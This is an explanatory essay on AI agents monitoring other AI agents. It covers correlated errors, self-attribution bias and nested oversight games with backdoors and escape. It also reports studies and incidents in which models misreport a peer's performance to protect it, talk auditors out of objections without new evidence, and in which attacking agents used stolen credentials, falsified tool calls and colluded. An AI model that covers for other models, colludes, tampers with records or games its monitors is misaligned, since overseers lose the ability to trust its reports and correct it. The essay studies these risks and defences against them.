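Most of the evidence on shared mistakes comes from exam questions and short texts, not from the monitoring of agents. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong answers, so two models that erred at random would choose the same one a third of the time. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average. In another set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

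Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Buying the monitor and the agent from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes.

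These percentages describe which wrong answer models choose when both are wrong, so they can't be used directly in the formula. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation that the formula requires. Nine models from seven families judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. If the misses of the two monitors above had the same correlation, they would jointly miss about 10% of bad payments.

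Kohli also converts the correlation into a number of independent votes. For k judges with an average correlation ρ, the formula is:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges at the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while the expected number for independent judges was less than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, only slightly more than the best single judge's 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points.

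Some of the sentences are ambiguous, so the models may share a reasonable interpretation rather than a mistake. But Kohli finds that differences in difficulty explain little of the result, and human annotators were much more independent on the same measure.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar problem with another panel, whose ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Using a different model therefore seems to help, but it still doesn't make the check independent.

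### Going easy on the watched agent

A supervisor that marks another model's work may favour models like itself. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine models judged the answers of 39 models to difficult questions, without an answer key. One large Qwen model accepted more answers from a much smaller Qwen model (71%) than from a large Llama model (67%), although the small Qwen model had scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the test (41%, against 51% for the Llama model).

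All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. This held after the researchers accounted for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 depending on the judge.

Shared mistakes, rather than favouritism, may explain this. A judge with no answer key will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer itself. Kim and colleagues give this explanation for a similar result, in which judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. If shared mistakes are the cause, telling the judge to be impartial won't help much, but giving it an answer key will. For payments, the owner's supplier list serves as the answer key.

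Goel and colleagues also found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more alike. An operator who upgrades both the assistant and the operations agent may therefore get two better models that are more likely to miss the same things.

Researchers can separate leniency from shared mistakes by showing a model the same action in two ways. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) did this with ten models in *Self-Attribution Bias*. The models tended to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation than when a user presented it in a new conversation. Just telling a model that it had written the action didn't have this effect.

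The effect was strongest when the model had just produced the action, so a test that uses prepared examples can make a self-checking agent look more reliable than it is. A simple remedy is for the operator to start the monitor in a fresh session and give it the agent's actions to review. This is a much better check than having an assistant review its own payments at the end of the conversation in which it made them.

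A monitor might also protect another agent on purpose. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tested eight models in invented workplaces where doing the job properly would get another model shut down. All eight sometimes acted to protect the other model, for example by misreporting its performance, although nobody had asked them to. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, points out that companies that use one agent to assess another may therefore get inaccurate assessments. Dawn Song, who led the research, told him that her team doesn't know why the models do this.

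*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, mostly found the same pattern, but the effect differed considerably in size for some of them. One model's results also changed when the original researchers reran their own test. The replication also replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, and the four models tested this way protected the human about as much as they had the AI. This counts against the idea that AI models are especially loyal to one another. They may instead be reluctant to give verdicts that have harsh consequences.

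If so, the operations agent shouldn't know what will happen to the assistant if it fails the check. To do the check, it needs only the payment, the supplier list and the limits. Someone else can decide whether to replace the assistant. None of these experiments tested this precaution, but it takes almost no effort.

### When the watched agent gets to reply

After a monitor spots a problem, the agent it watches can persuade it to change its verdict. Krishnan tested this in *Who Audits the Auditors?* with 150 borderline cases about purchasing, exceptions to access rules, and disclosure of a model's weaknesses. In each, an AI "actor" had some evidence for its decision but not enough to meet the written policy. An AI auditor gave a first verdict. In most versions, the actor then responded and the auditor gave a final verdict.

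In one case, an AI model had passed its overall test but did worse for some small-business customers. Under the policy, this weakness mattered unless someone had disclosed it or approved a remedy. The auditor objected at first. The actor conceded that the evidence was incomplete but argued for approval with a disclosure and later tests. In 12% of cases, an auditor that had objected changed its verdict to compliant, sometimes with caveats, after a response with no new evidence. Krishnan calls the result "caveat laundering" because the missing evidence becomes a caveat, which then serves as permission.

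When the actor had no chance to respond, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases. If the true rate without a response were also 12%, there would be about a 4% chance of seeing no wrong approvals in 25 cases. The results suggest that the response caused the problem, but the sample is small and a larger test would be more convincing.

Reminding the auditor to stay independent and not to accept a polished explanation in place of evidence cut the rate from 12% to 4%. The remaining failures were all in cases about disclosing a model's weaknesses. They were most common when the actor could read the auditor's full reasoning, which let it aim its reply at the point the auditor had left open.

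Krishnan suggests that an auditor that has objected to something as unsupported may approve it only after receiving supporting evidence or explaining why the requirement no longer applies. For the plumber's invoice, the operations agent would object that the account isn't on the owner's list. The assistant wouldn't meet that objection by saying that the plumber mentioned a new bank in his email, because that repeats the same evidence. Confirmation from the owner, after phoning the plumber on a known number, would be new evidence.

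Krishnan admits that the rule is strict and that a new argument about old facts is sometimes a good one. This strictness is less of a problem for payments than for judgement calls. An operator could also let the assistant submit documents without seeing the operations agent's reasoning, which would make it harder for the assistant to tailor its reply to that reasoning.

### METR's investigation

The investigation of the July 2026 break-in involved all three kinds of dependence. Wijk and colleagues used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse the roughly 1,300 transcripts. About 5% of the attacking agents also ran GPT-5.6 Sol, and nearly all the others ran another OpenAI model. The analysts' main evidence was the attackers' own record of what they had done and why.

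The work used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI for its models. The analysts produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only some of them by hand. One analyst missed a large amount of data for a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

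In the most revealing mistake, an analyst didn't make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with an innocent-sounding description. The investigators asked another analyst to review the write-up, but it made the account worse by saying the first may have overstated the problem, because the agent had approval from the other agents on the message board.

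The investigators saw no sign that either analyst was lying, but they couldn't rule out deception in the analysis as a whole. GPT-5.6 Sol had knowingly helped other agents with forbidden activity during the attack, and reading about that might have made it more likely to collude again. Hall and Thompson have started to study whether a model can faithfully audit another from the same company, which they consider an open question.

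The investigators could test some of the analysis against other evidence. To estimate how much of the activity their transcripts covered, they took 100 random messages from the agents' board and looked for the action that had produced each one. They also compared their reconstructed times with 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Checks like these can show that a record is reasonably complete, but not that an analyst has interpreted it fairly.

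Even the raw transcripts were open to doubt, because some contained falsified tool calls. The investigators acknowledge that sufficiently good tampering might leave no trace in the transcript. A monitor that reads only transcripts could not detect such tampering, whichever company made the model.

METR still had good reason to use AI. The investigators had only days on site, and they say that such an investigation would have been completely infeasible in that time without AI. The AI analysts were useful for finding passages for people to read, but much less reliable at judging what those passages meant.

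### The case for the strongest model

OpenAI's staff have a reasonable reply to the objection that a company shouldn't use its latest model to monitor itself. They say it currently makes sense to rely mainly on the most powerful models, and that they check every session several times with different monitors, including older models. They also say most of the misconduct they see comes from agents obsessed with completing a task, or with appearing to complete it. A monitor has a different task, so it has no obvious reason to cover for such an agent, even if both run on the same model.

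The reply is weaker if the worry is scheming, because a model that secretly pursues its own aims might decide not to report a copy of itself. Using an older model from the same company as the monitor gives some protection, but it may share the newer model's blind spots, and a small model trained to imitate a larger one may inherit the larger one's faults.

Some evidence suggests that monitors' skill matters more than differences in their origin. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) tested 24 monitors from nine families on code with hidden sabotage. Combining monitors from different families worked no better than combining equally capable ones from the same family. A panel's advantage over its best member shrank as the monitors improved, and no method of choosing a panel by the correlations between its members beat using the best monitor alone.

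Jha explains that disagreement between monitors can be misleading, because weak monitors often disagree when they make different mistakes, and good ones often agree because they both find the sabotage. A monitor that flags 5% of sessions at random is nearly useless, even though it is completely independent of every other monitor.

But Jha is the paper's only author, the test covered short pieces of code instead of long sessions, and Jha reports that adding only two monitors to the pool overturned an earlier finding about families. Jha also summarises an earlier study by Koran and colleagues, which found that varied groups of monitors usually beat one stronger monitor at about the same cost. All of those monitors came from the same base model, so varied instructions and training can help too. The groups no longer beat the single monitor consistently when it was much stronger.

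The formula fits both results. One monitor that misses 10% of faults is better than two that each miss 20%, if their misses have a correlation of 0.5, because the two together still miss 12%. An operator with one mediocre monitor should probably improve it before adding a second. Operators who already have the best model available can't do that, so they have to choose which second check to add.

An independent check then adds more than a second monitor that has the same detection rate d as the first, and a correlation of ρ with it, if the check catches more than d(1 − ρ) of all faults. When d is 0.8 and ρ is 0.5, the threshold is 40%, so an independent check that catches only half of all faults adds more than a second monitor that catches 80%. When ρ is 0.25, the threshold rises to 60%, and the same check adds less than the second monitor.

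False alarms also affect the choice. Independent monitors share fewer of them too, so together they flag more harmless sessions that someone has to review. If each of two monitors flags 5% of harmless sessions and either one can raise an alarm, together they flag 9.75% when their errors are independent and about 7.4% when the errors correlate at 0.5.

### Evidence that doesn't need an AI's judgement

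A check that doesn't use an AI model is the most likely to be independent of one. Cadena 3's *¿La solución para agentes de IA rebeldes?* reports that the technology blogger Simon Willison would rather have detailed logs of what agents do, which people can process with ordinary tools. He warns that a malicious agent that suspects another AI is watching may try to trick it. He thinks much of what went wrong at OpenAI and Anthropic was a failure of basic security, because neither company watched its agents' network traffic closely enough. Avery Pennarun, who runs the networking company Tailscale, says that little of this is new to people who work in security.

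Willison's argument is strongest for acts that leave a trace outside the agent's control. An agent that copied a database may be able to persuade another model that it had a good reason, but its explanation can't change a count of outgoing traffic kept on a separate machine. The machine has to be separate because a script can also produce the wrong result if it reads an edited log.

Conventional tools have blind spots too, since they find only what somebody thought to look for. They also reveal little about why an agent did something. Cadena 3 quotes Zack Korman, who runs the monitoring company Embroidery, as saying that a model's written reasoning is usually the clearest sign that something has gone wrong. An AI monitor can read that reasoning, unlike a tool that counts traffic. The article adds that the reasoning may become harder for outsiders to see.

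Some faults leave no useful trace to check. A script or a network log can't show whether a tight flight connection was worth the saving. For these faults, a capable model related to the one it monitors is better than an independent tool that has no information about the question.

For payments, though, a script can be a better second monitor than a related AI. Suppose 60% of the assistant's bad payments go to accounts that aren't on the owner's list, and the rest are overpayments to real suppliers. A script that compares every payee with the list catches 60% of bad payments, fewer than the operations agent's 80%. If the script and the operations agent miss bad payments independently, together they miss 8%, compared with 12% for the operations agent and a related AI monitor. The script costs almost nothing to run, but it will flag every legitimate new supplier.

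But the misses may not be independent. If the operations agent already looks up every payee reliably, its remaining misses are mostly overpayments, which the script can't detect either. The owner would then gain more from a script that compares each amount with the price the supplier originally quoted.

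## Who checks the monitor

A second check can catch some of what the operations agent misses, but someone still has to find out whether either check works. If another AI agent does this, its work needs to be checked too.

### The regress argument

The worry that this never ends is an old one. It's easier to assess as an argument with three premises:

1. Nobody can rely on an agent unless a monitor checks it.
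2. Every monitor is an agent.
3. No monitor can check, even indirectly, the monitor that checks it.

If all three are true, the operator needs an endless chain of monitors. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) traces this problem to the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it pointless for a husband to put his wife under guard because he couldn't trust the guards either. An endless supply of guards "is not usually available", so the argument seems to rule out enforcing any rule. But people enforce many rules fairly well, which suggests that at least one premise is false.

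The first premise is too strong. Hurwicz thinks some people, whom he calls intervenors, enforce rules because they believe in them, and he gives certain judges as an example. Training might give an AI monitor a similar disposition, but the operator can't assume it will, as Seymour Cash's leniency in Project Vend showed. The operator needs some evidence that a monitor works, but that evidence doesn't have to come from another monitor that watches it constantly.

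The second premise is false for simple devices. Hurwicz mentions car parks that need no guard because they slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. A script that compares payees with the owner's supplier list is similar. It can break, but nobody can talk it into changing its result, and once tested, it should keep working the same way until something around it changes.

Hurwicz counters the third premise with a circle of three guards. The first watches the treasure, the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first also watches the third. Voters can also complete such a circle. If the police and their elected supervisors are corrupt, the citizens whom the police watch can vote the supervisors out.

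Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objects to having guards watch each other in a circle because they could easily collude, partly because each has some indirect control over its own guard. He then studies a chain in which every monitor cares only about its own payoff and can take a bribe from the one it investigates. A monitor that finds wrongdoing will report it only if the reward is at least as large as the fine, since the culprit would pay a bribe of up to that amount to avoid being fined. But a large reward tempts monitors to invent accusations, so the fine for a false accusation also has to be large. The next monitor then needs an even larger reward to turn down a bribe from a false accuser, and so on.

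Strulovici proves that honest monitoring is impossible in such a chain unless rewards can grow without limit. Suppose an investigation costs 10% of the largest affordable reward and detects existing wrongdoing 80% of the time. By his formula, rewards would have to grow by at least 2% per link, so they would double within about 35 links and eventually exceed any budget. Each monitor's honesty depends on the next one's, so a failure far along the chain undoes honest monitoring at the start.

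AI monitors don't usually take bribes, but they can still agree on a false verdict. Krishnan's auditors did so when a well-argued reply persuaded them to drop their objections. Strulovici concludes that institutions need some people who behave ethically. Similarly, an operator needs to find out how a monitor behaves, because adding more monitors won't show that.

### Planted tests

One way to check a monitor is to give it a case with a known answer, as a sting operation does. Hurwicz describes an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share up to theirs. Senior judicial officials ended this with a sting. The arrests helped their careers, so they didn't have to be exceptionally virtuous to act.

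*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) turns this idea into a contract. Rahman's 2010 working paper gives the example of a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If she pays him a fixed wage, he can skip the count. If she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, he can give that report every night without counting. So Ann sometimes takes money from the till in secret. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't, so he has to count the money to know which report will get him paid.

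Rahman's more general version has a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. The owner tells Friday to work with probability μ and secretly tells him to shirk with probability 1 − μ. Monitoring takes effort that Robinson values at $1. The owner pays him $1/μ for correctly reporting work, $1/(1 − μ) for correctly reporting shirking, and nothing for a wrong report. If Robinson monitors, his expected pay is:

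μ × 1/μ + (1 − μ) × 1/(1 − μ) = $2

After subtracting his effort, Robinson is $1 better off. If he does nothing and always reports work, he earns μ × 1/μ, which is also $1, and he earns the same if he always reports shirking. He therefore loses nothing by doing his job, and slightly higher payments would make it the better choice.

The tests can be rare, but then the reward for catching a planted violation has to be large. If the owner plants a violation 5% of the time, Robinson, the monitor, gets $20 for catching one and about $1.05 for correctly reporting that there was none. If the owner plants one 1% of the time, the reward for catching it rises to $100. Rahman acknowledges that real employers can't pay unlimited amounts.

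The model also provides an answer to the regress. If Robinson finds a shortcut that produces the same reports as proper monitoring would, however Friday behaves, the owner has no reason to object, because the reports would still reveal any shirking. Only shortcuts that change the reports matter, and the owner can detect and discourage those. In practice, doing so depends on varying the tests, because a monitor that checks only account numbers will pass every test that involves a wrong account and still miss an overpayment.

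Organisations already use planted tests. Rahman mentions that US airport security superimposes images of bombs on screeners' displays, and that retailers send mystery shoppers to evaluate their staff. Work on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, sometimes includes images of known quality to check whether workers are paying attention.

### What carries over to AI

An AI monitor doesn't earn a wage, so Rahman's argument about effort doesn't apply directly. The closest equivalent to a wage is the reward a developer gives a model for good answers during training. Rahman's contract rewards a monitor for correctly reporting that nothing is wrong as well as for correct alarms. AI auditors seem to need both rewards too, since Rosu and Wang's early reward schemes encouraged false alarms.

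Planted tests also measure how reliably a monitor detects faults, whatever motivates it. A monitor with a detection rate of 80% or less has under a 5% chance of catching 14 independent planted faults in a row. Ruling out a rate of 90% or less with the same confidence takes 29 catches in a row, and ruling out 95% or less takes 59. At one test a week, 14 tests take just over three months, and the operator should restart the count after changing the monitor's model. A single miss immediately reveals a kind of fault that the monitor can overlook.

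Planting a good test is harder than it sounds. The assistant's owner could send a forged plumber's invoice that lists a spare account of his own, so that he keeps the money. But if the assistant spots the forgery and refuses to pay, the operations agent has no bad payment to find. The owner could tell the assistant to pay anyway, but the operations agent might read that instruction in the transcript. Rahman's contract has the same weakness, since it fails if Friday tells Robinson what the owner asked him to do. The owner would do better to make the wrong payment himself, in a way that leaves the same bank record as one of the assistant's payments.

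The test also has to be safe. The platform's operator could test the security agent by creating an unlisted administrator account, but a working account would be a real weakness. Disabling it would make the test safer, but a good auditor might reasonably dismiss a disabled account. Rahman suggests that Friday's planted deviation could be harmless, like changing the colour of his socks. This would show whether the monitor is looking, but not whether it recognises danger.

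A monitor may also recognise a test and behave differently, which would make its score misleading. The operator can reduce this risk by modelling tests on real past faults, varying when they run and keeping them out of any memory the monitor reads.

### Agents that can stop one another

An operator can divide control so that several agents are each able to prevent harm, instead of testing one monitor more thoroughly. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) defines an agent as responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point in the process, it could have guaranteed that no harm would occur, whatever the others did. A process has peer k-oversight if every harmful outcome has at least k responsible agents.

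Their example starts with three factories that must each dump a load of pollutant into a lake, one after another. Factory 1 can use Lake A or B, Factory 2 can use B or C, and Factory 3 can use A or C. Two loads in the same lake kill its fish. Suppose Factory 1 chooses A and Factory 2 chooses C. Factory 3 will now kill fish whatever it does. Factory 2 could have chosen B, but this wouldn't have guaranteed that the fish survived, because Factory 3 could still have chosen A. Nobody is responsible for the dead fish, so this process doesn't even have one-oversight.

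A later version has six factories, and it takes four loads to kill the fish in a lake. Factories 4, 5 and 6 have the same choices as 1, 2 and 3. An AI agent called Red decides for Factories 1 and 4, Amber for 2 and 5, and Green for 3 and 6.

If the first three loads go into three different lakes, no lake can reach four loads, because only two of the remaining factories can use any one lake. Otherwise one lake has two loads. For example, Factories 1 and 3 may both have chosen A. The fish in A will then die only if Factories 4 and 6 also choose it. Red controls one of these factories and Green controls the other, so either of them can save the fish without the other's help. The same reasoning works for the other lakes, so the process has two-oversight.

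Two agents would have been enough, with one deciding for the first three factories and the other for the last three. More generally, Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of the decisions gives k-oversight, some division among just k agents does too. They also give an efficient algorithm for finding one.

Two-oversight protects against one rogue agent, and (k + 1)-oversight protects against k rogue agents that collude, because at least one agent outside the group could still prevent the harm. But that agent has to notice the problem and act, so k-oversight is less useful if the agents tend to miss the same problems.

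For the personal assistant, an operations agent that can only send messages doesn't count towards k, because it can't stop a payment. If every payment needs approval from both agents, either can block a bad one, so the pair has two-oversight against bad payments. But the pair loses this guarantee if unpaid bills also count as harm. If the assistant never proposes paying a genuine bill, the operations agent can't pay it, and the assistant couldn't have guaranteed payment either, because the operations agent might have refused. As with the factories, a process that protects against one kind of harm can leave nobody able to prevent another.

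### Checking a sample of verdicts

An operator can also recheck a random sample of the monitor's real verdicts. The sample has to include passes, because rechecking alarms reveals false alarms but not missed faults. In the earlier example, about 1.1% of the security agent's passes miss a fault. A random sample of 100 passes would contain about one missed fault on average, with about a one in three chance of containing none.

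Planted tests measure the detection rate much faster when faults are this rare, but they cover only the faults that somebody thought to plant. Rechecking a sample of the work the monitor passed can reveal faults that nobody expected. The checker should use the original evidence, such as the bank record, because the monitor's explanation may repeat its mistake.

The best evidence that checking the monitors can work comes from a field experiment on pollution. The Indian state of Gujarat requires plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, less than a proper audit usually cost. At that price, some auditors were presumably making up readings.

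The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups of about the same size. One group stayed under the old system. For the other, they assigned auditors at random and paid them 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Independent engineers visited unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

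The engineers also took measurements at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. There, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Under the new system, false passes fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from using more honest auditors.

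The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much the rechecks alone contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, rechecks are a weak incentive if an auditor can still get more work by being lenient. The old system also had safeguards, including a threat to decertify auditors for inaccurate reports, but they hadn't worked.

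The comparison with AI has more serious limits. The auditors had a financial reason to lie and knew that somebody might recheck their work, whereas a model has no customers to please and may have no information about rechecks. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that rechecking alone would make an AI monitor more accurate. The engineers could also measure the same pollutants again, but no equivalent measurement exists for many of an AI monitor's judgements.

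The experiment is more informative about the people who set up monitors. A software team that needs a pass to release a product has the same reason to prefer a lenient auditor as a polluting plant does. Someone outside the team should therefore choose the monitor's model, write its instructions and set its threshold.

Duflo and colleagues see their rechecks as a good substitute for Rahman's planted violations, because pollution varies enough on its own. This suggests that operators should recheck a sample of the monitor's real verdicts where faults are common, and rely more on planted tests where faults are rare.

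### Whether more layers help

A third agent may catch more faults if it examines the same payments as the operations agent, but not if it reviews only the operations agent's alarms. Sometimes each layer is reliable only if the previous one succeeded, so every extra layer adds another chance of failure.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies this last case. In nested oversight, a trusted weak model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger model. In the experiments, models played four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading oversight. In one game the Houdini hides a backdoor in a program, and in another it tries to escape from a fictional AI company.

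They rate the players with Elo scores, as in chess. If the Guard's score in a game is G and the Houdini's is H, then:

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Dividing the oversight into more steps makes the gap at each step smaller, but the Guard has to win every step. Suppose the strongest model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill to either side. The formula gives these chances of success:

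| Guard's advantage when both sides are equally able | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 56% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 94% | 93% |

A second oversight step helps if catching misconduct is easier than hiding it, but in these examples a third adds nothing. If catching it is no easier than hiding it, one step is best, though even that usually fails.

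From their game measurements, Engels and colleagues estimate that nested oversight across a gap of 400 points would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate game, but only 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in the backdoor game and 9.4% in the escape game. These percentages shouldn't be taken as estimates for current systems, because the games are simplified and the models that played them are now old. The results are still a good reason to make the monitor's task easier before adding another layer. For example, with the owner's supplier list, even a fairly weak monitor can catch a much stronger assistant paying the wrong account.

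Layers of oversight with different jobs are probably more useful than layers that repeat the same one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) recommends at least three layers of human oversight: people who can stop individual outputs in real time, developers who look for problems across many tasks, and compliance officers who enforce laws and contracts. On the hosting platform, one person might approve large data exports, while another reviews a month of the security agent's verdicts for signs that the agent is getting worse.

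### The person at the top

A hierarchy of monitors has to end with somebody who cares about the outcome and has the power to act. The operator usually meets both conditions, but may still fail to notice a problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* counts unchecked harm as an oversight failure when a supervisor is nominally responsible for catching it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a review and position paper, argues that overseeing agents makes people worse at it. People who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention (approval fatigue). People also tend to accept automated suggestions even when these are wrong (automation bias), and to agree with an AI system's answer if they see it before forming their own (anchoring).

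Other effects take longer to appear. The paper applies psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation" to AI agents. The more a system can do by itself, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared they are when something goes wrong. People also lose track of what the system is doing. A monitoring hierarchy could make this worse. An owner who sees only a daily summary showing that everything passed may not look at a payment for months, and may then struggle to recognise a bad one.

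Developers often train models on human feedback, so careless approvals could also teach future agents bad behavior. Much of the paper's evidence comes from self-reports and from older kinds of automation, so it's unclear how large these effects are for people who oversee agents.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested oversight more directly, with 36 participants who supervised agents writing code. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but none of these checks gave them what they needed to spot a defect that caused no visible error. They also sometimes misread the results. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially. An operator's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether a check worked.

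One remedy is to tell the person exactly what to compare. Someone told to "review these five payments" may only glance at them, but someone told to "find each payee's account number on the supplier list" has to check the evidence that would expose a fraud. The reviewer should reach a verdict before seeing the monitor's, so as not to be anchored by it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and adding some friction to approvals.

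Planted tests also work on people, such as airport screeners. A colleague could slip a known error into the passes that the operator samples. This doesn't restart the regress, because the colleague only has to remember where the error is and needn't be a better judge than the operator.

The owner of a personal assistant may not have a colleague who can do this. But other people also lose money when his agents fail, and like Hurwicz's voters, they have their own reasons to speak up. If the assistant pays the wrong account, the plumber will eventually ask for his $180. The owner's agents can't stop the plumber from noticing that he hasn't been paid, though the money may be gone by then.
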